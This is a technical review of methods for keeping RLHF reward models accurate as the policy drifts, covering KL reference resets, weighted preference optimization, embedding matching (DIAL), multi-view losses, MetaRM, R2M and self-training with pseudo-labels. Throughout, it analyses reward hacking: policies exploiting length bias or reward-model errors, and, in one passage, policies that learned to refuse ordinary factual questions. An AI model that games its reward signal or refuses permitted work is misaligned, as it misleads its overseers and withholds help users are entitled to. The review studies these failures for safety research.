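A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), strengthens the case for the KL reference. The researchers kept the reward model fixed and periodically moved the reference to the current policy. With Pythia 1B on TL;DR and the same gold model, this raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, more than the weighted method had achieved. The comparison is loose because the later paper used a different reinforcement learning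 algorithm and tuned the KL penalty for Pythia.

A new reference loosens the constraint on the policy. The best policy after k rounds with penalty strength β is the same as the best policy after a single round with strength β/k. But when Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues used a weaker penalty from the start, or weakened it on a schedule, the gold reward stayed lower than with new references. They also had the gold model label fresh policy samples during training. The fixed reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on these samples fell within each round once the reward had levelled off. They attribute this to long rounds letting the policy settle where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward, and where the reward model tends to be more accurate. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, not text, but this explanation would also explain why longer rounds worked better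 in the earlier paper.

Qwen 2.5 1.5B is the exception. Moving the KL reference left its win rate almost unchanged, at 82.0% compared with 82.5%, whereas the weighted method gained 9 points. Refitting the reward model may therefore help in some settings. The new KL reference probably accounts for most of the improvement with Pythia 1B, and there is no good evidence that the weights contributed.

### Weighted Preference Optimization

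An earlier method weights the policy's own training loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) multiply each pair's DPO loss by the probabilities of its two responses under the current policy. They imagine sampling pairs from the policy and keeping only those that already have a label, so that each labeled pair would appear in proportion to π(y_w|x)·π(y_l|x).

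This weight leaves out the denominator, the old model's probability of writing the response. Ackermann and colleagues note that it therefore corrects the shift only if the old model was equally likely to write every response. Suppose the current policy writes responses A and B with probability 0.4 each, while the old model wrote A with probability 0.4 and B with 0.1. The old data then contain four times as many copies of A as of B. Importance weights of 1 for A and 4 for B make the two responses count equally, but the simpler weights of 0.4 each leave A counting four times as much. The simpler weight is more practical, though, because it doesn't require the old model's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues could not have computed those for their 63,000 training pairs, which were written by a mixture of other models, including GPT-4.

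They also stabilize the weights differently. They take the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which reduces the effect of length, and divide it by the value expected for text sampled from the policy. This gives the policy's responses weights near 1 even on prompts where it is uncertain. The weights can still differ substantially between pairs, unlike the nearly constant ones in Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling.

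Zhou and colleagues measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2. Averaged over five seeds, weighting raised the win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral 7B policy and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. Weighting by the rejected response alone gave most of the benefit, but weighting by the preferred response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. This difference may not carry over to reward models, since it concerns which responses the policy learns to avoid. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully close the gap to training on the policy's own responses.

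The gains were less reliable when Ackermann and colleagues tested the method. Weighting did better than DPO in three of their six comparisons and worse in the other three, although they describe the improvement as consistent. They used a version without the division step because the public code did not include it. In the original experiments, omitting that step reduced the gain with Mistral from 3.8 points to 1.4.

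### Other weighted reward models

Two papers from 2026 weight the reward model's training data in other ways. *Beyond IPS* (2026) studies online advertising, where a company wants to compare several candidate policies using records from the one it ran. It trains one reward model on data weighted toward a mixture of all the candidates. The advertising system doesn't record the probabilities of its past choices, so the method must estimate the ratios from data, which adds another source of error. A similar mixture might suit a language model developer who wants one reward model to serve several checkpoints.

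*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains Bradley-Terry reward models on human preference data, using example weights learned to improve performance on a target dataset rather than policy ratios. This could also reduce the influence of careless or irrelevant labels. Policy ratios do not identify such labels and may increase their influence. However, adapting a reward model to a new policy this way would presumably require some labeled examples of that policy's responses.

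## Can unlabeled outputs improve the reward model's internal representation?

A reward model's transformer turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a final layer turns the embedding into a score. Training on unlabeled policy samples can change how the transformer encodes text. Suppose the old labels cover only formally written answers and favor correct ones over wrong ones. If the transformer learns to encode informal answers the way it encodes formal ones, the preference for correct answers carries over to informal answers without new labels.

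Two methods use unlabeled policy samples to adjust the reward model's internal representation. The multi-view method of Lang and colleagues makes the representations of two responses to the same prompt more similar. DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), makes the embeddings of unlabeled text, as a group, resemble those of labeled text.

### Two responses as two views

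The multi-view method starts after an ordinary RLHF run. The trained policy generates ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Combining a prompt x with two of its responses gives two "views", v₁ = (x, y₁) and v₂ = (x, y₂). Lang and colleagues assume that both views contain the same task-relevant information and therefore differ only superficially.

Two small networks on top of the transformer turn each view into the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the representation z is a draw from it. The multi-view information bottleneck loss is

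$$L_M = -I(z_1;z_2) + D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z|v_1)\,\|\,p(z|v_2)\big)$$

The first term contains the mutual information, which measures how much one representation reveals about the other:

$$I(z_1;z_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z_1,z_2)}{p(z_1)\,p(z_2)}\right]$$

The first term, the mutual information, is zero if the two variables are independent. The second term is the symmetrized KL divergence, the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, it is 0.5 if their means are 1 apart and 2 if they are 2 apart. Giving every input the same representation would reduce the second term to zero, but the first term discourages this because the mutual information would also be zero.

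The reward model minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on the old labels plus 0.5 × L_M. A new policy then starts from the SFT model again and trains against this reward model.

This loss makes the representations of two responses to the same prompt more alike, but a reward model has to tell those responses apart. The paper doesn't discuss this conflict, but it follows from the equations. The policy draws the two responses independently given the prompt, so I(z₁;z₂) can't exceed the information that z₁ contains about the prompt. Encoding whether y₁ is an unusually good answer can't raise this limit, and it increases the KL term. The loss therefore treats quality as a superficial feature and preserves information about the prompt, which matters less for ranking because both responses share it.

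The old labels limit the damage because they still train the reward model to separate good responses from bad ones. The two added networks can also limit it, because the multi-view loss acts through them and they can discard differences that the transformer keeps for scoring. But if they discard those differences, the loss may not help much.

### Small gains in win rate

On the 805 *AlpacaFarm* prompts, the multi-view method raised the win rate from 46.8% to 49.1% with simulated annotators and from 55.1% to 56.5% with human ones. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference is 2.5 points, which is larger than either gain. Using the same prompts for both policies probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. However, the baseline figures come from the original *AlpacaFarm* paper, so differences between the two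 training runs may also have contributed to the gains.

Two smaller tests also showed gains, but they add little evidence. The win rate rose from 47.5% to 48.5% on 100 prompts (one additional win) and from 57.5% to 61.3% on 80 prompts (three additional wins).

Lang and colleagues also tried dropping the KL term, which gave 48.1%, and using a contrastive loss built from the same pairs, which gave 48.2%. They conclude that the full loss removes superficial information, but differences of a point are too small to support this. They did not include a reward model retrained on the old labels alone, and they report no accuracy for the multi-view reward model, so its recovery fraction is unknown. Ackermann and colleagues later retested only the other half of the framework, which generates preference labels.

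### MetaRM spreads scores apart

MetaRM, a method from the same year, does nearly the opposite. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) introduced it, and Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it over several rounds of RLHF in *MetaRM*. They had noticed that the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt moved closer together as the policy trained, and took this as a sign that the reward model could no longer tell the responses apart.

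Let J measure how far apart the scores of policy samples for the same prompt are, and let L be the Bradley-Terry loss on the old labels. Each update has two steps:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$$

The first step temporarily changes the parameters to spread apart the scores of policy samples. The second step uses the old labels to compute a correction at the changed parameters, then applies it to the original parameters. To a first approximation, this favors parameters for which learning from the old labels also spreads those scores apart.

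A wider spread of scores doesn't mean a better ranking, because multiplying every score by ten would raise J without changing the order of any pair. A narrower spread may also be accurate, since a trained policy's responses can become more similar in quality.

Human judges preferred the policy's summaries to the SFT model's in 54% of cases after the first round, 77% after the fourth and 69% after the fifth. On two dialogue tasks, the win rate peaked in the third round. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so the rise is clear but the later declines are within sampling noise. Dou and colleagues compared the best round with ordinary PPO, but not with further rounds of PPO using an unchanged reward model, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. They checked the reward model's accuracy only on the old kind of preference data, where it matched the accuracy of an ordinarily trained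 reward model.

The multi-view loss and MetaRM work in opposite directions, and both papers report better policies. Neither measured gold agreement on policy samples.

### DIAL: matching two sets of embeddings

DIAL comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model from a source domain with labels to a target domain without them. For a drifting policy, the old comparisons would be the source domain and the policy's samples would be the target domain.

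The method measures the gap between the two sets of embeddings by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. If the policy's embeddings were the old ones shifted by 3 units, the distance would be 3. Unlike KL divergence, this measure stays finite when the two sets don't overlap. It has an equivalent form that a neural network can estimate:

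$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}[f(e)] - \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[f(e)]$$

Here f can be any function whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. DIAL adds a small network, the critic d, to play the role of f. Training the critic maximizes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}[d(e)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabeled}}[d(e)]}_{L_{\mathrm{wd}}} \;-\; \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla d(e)\|-1)^2\big]$$

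The second term, a gradient penalty, keeps the critic's slope close to 1. The transformer and the reward layer then minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on the labeled pairs plus λ times the estimated distance L_wd.

Wu and Choudhury used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with three critic updates for each model update and λ = 0.01.

### What the bound assumes

Wu and Choudhury offer a theoretical guarantee. They define the error ε as the average of σ(r(x,y_l) − r(x,y_w)), roughly the chance that the reward model prefers the wrong response. If the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, their theorem bounds the target error by

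$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

where μ_S and μ_T are the distributions of labeled and unlabeled prompt-response pairs. The proof also assumes that the same true preference applies to both.

These assumptions aren't enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose people prefer answers closer to 400 words, but the reward model's score rises by 0.01 per word. The old pairs compare answers of 290 and 490 words. People prefer the longer one, which the reward model also scores higher, so its error is σ(−2), or 0.12. The policy now writes answers of 310 and 510 words, and people prefer the shorter one. The distributions are only 20 words apart, so the bound on the error is 0.22, but the actual error is σ(2), or 0.88.

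The proof accounts for the small change in the responses but not for the possibility that this change reverses which one people prefer. Bounds in domain adaptation usually include a term for this. DIAL builds on the method in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017). That paper's bound for classifiers adds the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both domains.

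The theorem also uses the distance between the original texts, which training can't change, whereas DIAL shrinks the distance between embeddings. A similar guarantee for embedding distances would require the embeddings to preserve everything that determines the true preference.

### How much accuracy DIAL recovers

Wu and Choudhury trained comparison models on labels from the target domain, so recovery fractions can be calculated. These fractions measure transfer between fixed datasets, not adaptation to a policy. The figures are accuracies except in the last row, which gives the correlation with human essay scores.

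| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal to informal posts, legal advice | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 83% |
| Formal to informal posts, science | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Formal to informal posts, simple explanations | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 43% |
| English to three other languages, average | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | about 100% |
| Ten labeled examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 49% |
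| Essay fragments to whole essays | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 18% |

Several of these fractions are imprecise because the gaps are small. For legal advice, the reported standard errors alone imply an uncertainty of about 17 percentage points. The fractions also depend on which model is used for comparison. A model trained on both source and target labels reached 0.78 on legal advice, which would lower the recovery fraction to 71%.

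Recovery was highest where the source and target differed mainly in language or style. These datasets were made by machine-translating Reddit posts or rewriting them formally, so the good and bad answers in one set had close counterparts in the other. The essays required a larger change, from fragments of 10 to 100 words to full texts of 200 to 600. For the essays, adding a text-generation loss on the source data gave a correlation of 0.567 without any unlabeled essays, so most of DIAL's small gain may not depend on them.

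Matching can also correct some wrongly learned preferences. In one test, the reward model had to pick the odd item out of five, such as a vegetable among four fruits. When the source lists are mostly fruit, a model can succeed by learning "not fruit", but this rule fails on target lists that are mostly vegetables. DIAL raised average accuracy from 32% to 56% across 20 combinations of food categories, compared with 20% for guessing.

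This is probably because matching discourages features whose frequency changes between the two sets. Non-fruits made up 20% of the source items but about 95% of the items in the vegetable lists, while the odd one out made up exactly 20% of the items in both. Matching could help against a policy that exploits length, because the frequency of long answers changes during training. But the frequency of good answers changes too, so matching may also suppress the features that identify them.

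### When matching does harm

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves that matched representations and a low source error don't guarantee a low target error. In the paper's counterexample, source points lie on a line between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. Target points lie between 1 and 2 on the same line and are positive below 1.5. A single rule that labels points between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive classifies all of them correctly.

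Moving the source points one unit to the right and the target points one unit to the left makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so their distributions match perfectly. But the positive source points now lie above 0.5 and the positive target points below it. Any classifier that gets a position right for one set gets it wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. A classifier with perfect accuracy on the source would therefore get every target point wrong.

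The same conflict can arise with human preferences, even though they don't depend on which policy wrote a text, because matching can give an exploit and a good answer the same embedding.

Harm is unavoidable when the proportion of good responses changes and the match is perfect. For the distributions of labels Y and representations Z, Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \frac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

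whenever the labels differ at least as much as the representations. The Jensen-Shannon distance d_JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Better matching reduces the second distance and so raises the minimum combined error.

Suppose, as a simplification, that every response is either good or bad. Half of the labeled responses are good, because each pair has one chosen and one rejected response. The policy has learned an exploit, and only 10% of its responses are good. With perfect matching, the formula gives a minimum combined error of 7%, but counting gives a much higher minimum. A classifier that is always right on the labeled data calls half of those responses good. After perfect matching, it must also call half of the policy's responses good, so at least 40% of the policy's responses are exploits that it mistakes for good answers.

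The opposite change also causes errors. If 90% of the policy's responses are good, perfect matching places at least 40% of them among the bad ones. This problem is hard to avoid because successful training is supposed to change the proportion of good responses. The effect on rankings depends on which responses the matching misplaces, and imperfect matching can do less harm.

Zhao and colleagues used a similar adversarial method to transfer digit classifiers between three image collections. Accuracy on the target collection rose for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source collection kept improving. Stopping early would have helped, but finding the peak requires target labels.

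The follow-up paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), proposes correcting for the change in class proportions, then matching the distributions within each class. To apply this to a reward model, a developer would need to estimate what fraction of the policy's responses are good. The existing reward model can't estimate this reliably if it scores exploits as good answers.

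### DIAL on a changing policy

Wu and Choudhury ran one experiment on policy drift using XSTest, a set of questions that test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on 227 prompts for 20 epochs of PPO. After each epoch, the policy wrote one response per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model using these responses as unlabeled target data. The baseline kept its original reward model.

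A larger language model judged whether the policy had complied or refused, and the true reward was the share of correct decisions. On average over three seeds, the policy trained with DIAL improved faster and did better on held-out prompts.

The researchers measured only the policy's decisions, so neither gold agreement nor a recovery fraction is available. Adaptation combined matching with further training on the old preferences, and separating their effects would require a control without the matching term. The DIAL runs also used a decreasing learning rate, though the researchers found that this didn't help the baseline.

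Matching did no visible harm here, despite the risk Zhao and colleagues describe. The small weight on the matching term may have limited that risk. The task was also narrow. Only compliance and refusal counted as outcomes, so a policy had few ways to produce an unfamiliar exploit.

### Later approaches

Unlabeled responses can also serve as ordinary training text. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to generate pairs of responses to a prompt, then teaches it which response people prefer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way was 5.1 points more accurate on RewardBench than a comparable generative reward model. This approach doesn't force good and bad responses to share an embedding, but the paper doesn't test it on a drifting policy. In DIAL's baselines, however, adding next-word prediction on the target text lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 73.3% in the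 test with ten labeled examples.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also compresses the reward model's representation, and looks for outliers in it to detect exploits.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model. Their method, R2M, freezes the reward model's transformer and trains only the scoring layer and an attention module that takes the activations as input. Each training pair consists of the responses that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest for a prompt. An additional loss makes one response stand out from the others, so R2M, like MetaRM, separates responses that the multi-view loss would draw together.

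Accuracy on a held-out preference dataset rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. These gains are larger than most methods achieve without new labels, but the test pairs did not come from the drifted policy. With a Llama policy, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer with self-generated labels gave 31.0%, and running the full method with random noise in place of the activations gave 25.4%, so the activations seem to contribute useful information.

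R2M's score depends on the policy's internal state as well as on the text, so two policies could receive different rewards for the same response. This may create a new kind of exploit, in which reinforcement learning favors activations that raise the score without improving the answer. This risk is an inference from R2M's design. Researchers could test for it by holding the text fixed and checking whether its score rises as the policy trains.

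## Can a reward model label the policy's outputs itself?

A reward model can rank any two responses, including ones that no person has compared. Self-training uses those rankings as training data:

1. Draw pairs of responses from the current policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Keep the pairs whose ranking seems reliable, and give each one a pseudo-label that marks the higher-scoring response as preferred.
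3. Retrain the reward model on the old human labels and the pseudo-labels together, and repeat if desired.

Pseudo-labels contain no new human judgement, so any improvement has to come from the selection in step 2 or from how the network generalizes from one pair to another.

### Why labeling every pair adds nothing

Suppose the reward model scores response A 0.85 points above response B, so it predicts a 70% chance that people prefer A. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference is the model's probability for A minus the label's probability for A. If the developer uses the model's own 70% as the label, the slope is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 and the network doesn't change. If the developer rounds the label up to 100%, the slope is −0.30, so training widens the gap in A's favor without changing the ranking.

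The same holds for a whole dataset. If the reward model ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, a new network that fits all 100 pseudo-labels also ranks 70 correctly. The new network can even be slightly worse than the original. In *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), retraining a reward model on unfiltered pseudo-labels lowered its accuracy on human comparisons of Reddit summaries from 70.9% to 70.2%. Because fitting every pseudo-label doesn't improve accuracy, *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) discards uncertain pairs.

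Filtering out uncertain pairs can help because the reward model scores every pair with the same parameters, so training on one pair can change how it ranks the responses in another. If the model is usually right when it is confident, the remaining labels are mostly correct, and training on them may improve its rankings of the uncertain pairs.

### How filtering can entrench an error

A reward model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its labels are right when the model is confidently wrong about some feature. In a hypothetical example, the reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 2 points for a long one, although people care only about correctness. A filter keeps only the pairs that the model labels with at least 80% confidence.

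| Higher-scoring response | Lower-scoring response | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | Wrong and short | 95% | Yes |
| Long | Short, equally correct | 88% | Yes |
| Correct | Wrong, same length | 73% | No |
| Wrong and long | Correct and short | 73% | No |

No kept label contradicts what people want, but the longer response wins in every kept pair, and the filter has dropped the pairs that would separate the value of correctness from that of length. After four gradient steps on one kept pair of each kind, with a learning rate of 1, length is worth 2.5 points and correctness only 1.1. The reward model's confidence in the long, wrong answer now exceeds 80%, so the next round treats that mistake as a reliable label.

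The human labels in the training mix can keep self-training from reinforcing a bias toward long answers, but only if enough of them compare long wrong answers with short correct ones. If the labels also favor length, self-training will reinforce the bias.

### The best and worst of many samples

In West-of-N, Pace and colleagues have the policy generate 64 responses to each prompt. A preference model trained on human labels then picks the best and worst responses in a knockout tournament. The reward model trains on these best-worst pairs and an equal number of human-labeled pairs.

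They prove a guarantee for these labels. Let P* be the true probability that people prefer one response to another, and suppose the preference model's estimate is never off by more than ε. As the number of samples grows,

$$P^*(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

The proof assumes that people's preference is certain for at least one pair of responses. The preference model's probabilities are off by at most ε, so it gives that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε, and the pair it selects must score at least as high. The true probability for the selected pair can be lower by another ε, which leaves at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, at least 80% of the labels are correct, but with ε = 0.25 the guarantee falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

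The guarantee is weak because ε has to cover every possible pair, including exploits. If the preference model is 95% confident in a response that people would choose 10% of the time, ε is at least 0.85 and the guarantee disappears. Taking the best of many samples also makes selecting such a response more likely. Pace and colleagues recognize this risk but saw no decline up to 64 samples. By the best-of-n formula given earlier, 64 samples correspond to a KL divergence of only 3.2, whereas reinforcement learning can reach several tens.

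They tested the selection rule on Reddit summaries with 11-billion-parameter T5 models. In the table below, accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with held-out human comparisons. The win rate is how often the reward model's pick from 64 responses beat a single response from the SFT model, according to a separate preference model.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
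| With unfiltered pseudo-labels | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Some of this gain probably came from a better teacher. The preference model that chose the pairs reads both responses together, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them separately. Its accuracy was 72.5%, the same as the retrained reward model's, so the retrained model may only have matched its teacher. Teachers that score responses separately gave smaller gains.

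Pace and colleagues report that best-worst pairs helped at least as much as an equal number of additional human labels. But those human labels covered responses that were very unlikely under the policy, so the result doesn't show how best-worst pairs compare with fresh labels on the policy's outputs. When they repeated the procedure with samples drawn after reinforcement learning, the gain in accuracy on the old human comparisons shrank, while the win rate of the selected responses continued to rise. The rising win rate is encouraging for adaptation, but the judge was another T5 model trained on the same kind of human data and may share some of the reward model's errors.

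### A confidence threshold

The use of confidence thresholds in reward learning began with control tasks. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots from comparisons of short clips of behavior, and kept a pseudo-label only if the reward model's confidence exceeded 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task. They also cropped the clips at random, assuming that a slightly shifted clip should have the same label. On a window-opening task, their method performed about as well with 400 comparisons as the underlying method alone did with 2,500. A script with access to the true reward labeled the comparisons, so these labels contained no human inconsistency, and the script continued to label new behavior during training.

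He et al. apply self-training to language, keeping only the labels that meet a confidence threshold of 80%. They trained reward models on part of a collection of about 700,000 labeled pairs, removed the labels from the rest, and ran three rounds of self-training. For comparison, they also trained models on all the original labels. With labels for a quarter of the data, self-training raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 52.4% to 62.5% on RewardBench. Full labeling reached 65.8%, so self-training recovered 76% of the gain from full labeling. With labels for a sixteenth of the data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 68.8% to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for full labeling, which is 88% of the gain.

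These are large recoveries, but the unlabeled pairs came from the same datasets as the labeled ones. The threshold rule depends on high-confidence predictions being accurate. He et al. checked this for Gemma and found that its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy better after self-training. That check doesn't cover a policy that has learned to produce responses the reward model overrates.

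PairRM, the third model, is a small reward model trained only on its own pseudo-labels. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, so training on confident labels can correct rankings elsewhere. But on difficult chat questions, where the better response is often the simpler one, its accuracy fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. The larger Llama model improved on the same questions, from 40.8% to 59.2%.

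### Agreement among samples

Synthetic preference generation, the clustering method of Lang and colleagues from the first section, uses the policy's consistency instead of the reward model's confidence. It puts two responses in the same cluster if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other. When the largest cluster contains at least five of the ten responses, the method labels the highest-scoring response in that cluster as preferred to a random response from outside it.

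Labeling outputs by agreement works when right answers agree with one another more than wrong answers do. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the policy is right 60% of the time. In ten samples, the right answer is in the majority 63% of the time and the wrong answer 17%, and the two tie otherwise. If the policy is wrong 60% of the time, these figures are reversed, because agreement amplifies whichever answer is more common.

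The rule often suits factual questions because they have one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Good biographies or poems can differ completely in content, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of their quality. The threshold removes many such prompts. A request to describe the life of King Charles II had an agreement of 0.1 and produced no pair, while a request to explain why the sky is blue had an agreement of 0.6 and produced one. This avoids some bad labels, but it also leaves the reward model without pseudo-labels for the open-ended prompts where human preferences are hardest to specify.

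Reinforcement learning can also make an exploit the most common response. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, some policies refused to answer most ordinary factual questions. Ten such refusals would mostly mean the same thing, so the clustering rule would usually rank a refusal above an answer. This is an inference, since no experiment has applied the rule to those policies.

Lang and colleagues compared their pseudo-labels with those of *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated annotator, and 59% matched, or 55% without the agreement threshold. The reward model's own ranking of two policy samples matched 56% of the time, so clustering improved on plain self-labeling by only three points. The responses labeled as preferred were also longer, averaging 510 characters compared with 449 for the rejected ones. Human annotators in *AlpacaFarm* chose the longer response 62% of the time, so a simple preference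 for length might do as well as the clustering, though the 62% comes from different pairs and judges.

After retraining, the policy's win rate on *AlpacaFarm* rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated annotators and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human ones. With simulated annotators, a reward model retrained on its own unfiltered rankings, without clustering, gave 48.9%. More than half of the 3.4-point gain may therefore have come from retraining alone. That gain is also only about 1.4 times its standard error, if the errors in the two win rates are independent.

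### The rerun

Ackermann and colleagues tested synthetic preference generation on two tasks with two smaller policies, and it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of the four settings.

| Policy and task | PPO | Synthetic preference generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Reddit summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, *AlpacaFarm* instructions | 66.1% | 60.8% |
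| Pythia 1B, *AlpacaFarm* instructions | 21.3% | 23.6% |

The comparison was not entirely fair, because PPO had 50% more training samples. Lang and colleagues' procedure also restarts the policy from the SFT model after updating the reward model, so part of the training only produces samples for labeling. The shorter training may not explain the whole gap, because the policy's reward in these experiments had roughly stopped rising after 100,000 samples. Ackermann and colleagues also wrote their own implementation, which may differ from the original in important ways.

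Results also varied so much between seeds that the 5.8-point deficit for Pythia on Reddit summaries is about the size of its standard error. The other three comparisons are single runs. The rerun removes most of the reason to expect a reliable gain from clustering, but it doesn't prove that clustering harms a reward model.

The rule may also work poorly for summaries. Two good summaries of the same post can mention different details, so that neither implies the other. The largest cluster would then reflect the details the policy mentions most often, which may not be the ones readers want.

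### When self-training should work

Theorists have identified two situations in which a model can learn from its own labels. One depends on expansion, which means that any small group of examples within a class has many neighbors of the same class outside the group. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2021) applies this condition to a classifier that fits pseudo-labels while also giving similar inputs the same label. If the initial pseudo-labels are accurate enough and neighbors rarely belong to different classes, the correctly labeled neighbors outweigh the errors.

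Suppose 20% of pseudo-labels are wrong, scattered at random, and each response takes the majority label of its ten nearest neighbors. Six or more of the ten are wrong only 0.6% of the time, so nearly all errors disappear. If the wrong labels instead all belong to exploits that resemble only one another, each exploit's neighbors are mislabeled too, and the error rate stays at 20%. Random cropping in Park and colleagues' method encourages agreement between neighbors. The three language-model methods above do not similarly require slightly reworded responses to receive the same label.

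The other favorable situation is gradual shift, which Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) study in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Suppose an answer is good if its level of detail exceeds a cutoff, and the right cutoff rises from 0 to 3 as answers get longer. Good answers are always 1 unit above the cutoff and bad ones 1 unit below. If the policy jumps straight to long answers, the good ones are at 4 and the bad ones at 2. The old cutoff of 0 labels them all good, so half of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

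Now suppose the cutoff rises in six steps of 0.5. After the first step, good answers lie at 1.5 and bad ones at −0.5, so the old cutoff still separates them. Retraining moves the cutoff to 0.5, halfway between them, and the remaining steps work the same way. Every pseudo-label is correct, even though no new human labels are used.

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on the error for gradual shifts of this kind, provided that each step is small compared with the gap between the classes and the proportions of the classes stay the same. The bound grows by a constant factor at every step. If that factor were 2, an initial error of 1% could grow to 32% after five steps, so using many tiny steps weakens the guarantee.

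### Does policy drift meet these conditions?

Parts of RLHF fit the theory well. A developer can save the policy as often as needed and adapt the reward model in small steps. Randomizing the order of the responses in each pair also keeps the proportions constant, as the theory requires, because each position then contains the better response half the time. This avoids the problem described in the previous section.

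A gap between the classes is less certain. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt often become closer in quality, so many pairs lie near the boundary, where a small error reverses the label. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's own rankings were 56% accurate, which suggests that this can be a serious problem.

A more basic difficulty, inferred from how RLHF works, is that the shift depends on the reward model's mistakes. In the gradual-shift theory, the data move for reasons unrelated to the classifier's errors, but a policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. At the settings described in the first section, an advantage of half a standard deviation in reward can multiply a response's odds by about 150. An exploit with that advantage could grow from 1% of responses to 60%. Nearly half of all random pairs would then compare an exploit with an ordinary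 response, and the reward model would label all of them wrongly, often with high confidence.

Frequent self-training can't correct a reward model that already overrates an exploit when it first appears. Self-training is better suited to errors caused by unfamiliar but harmless changes, such as a new style or format, as long as the reward model still ranks most similar responses correctly.

### Unlabeled responses from other models

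*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much less pseudo-labels help when the source of the responses changes. It trains a reward model for each user on the few pairs that user has labeled, plus pseudo-labeled single responses from a shared pool.

Labeling single responses creates another problem, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Scores of 101 and 100 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for another rank both pairs correctly, but using the same cutoff for good answers on both prompts would misjudge at least one of the four responses. Xu and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the average score of each labeled pair towards zero. For users in the original training data, training on the unlabeled pool raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty and lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without it.

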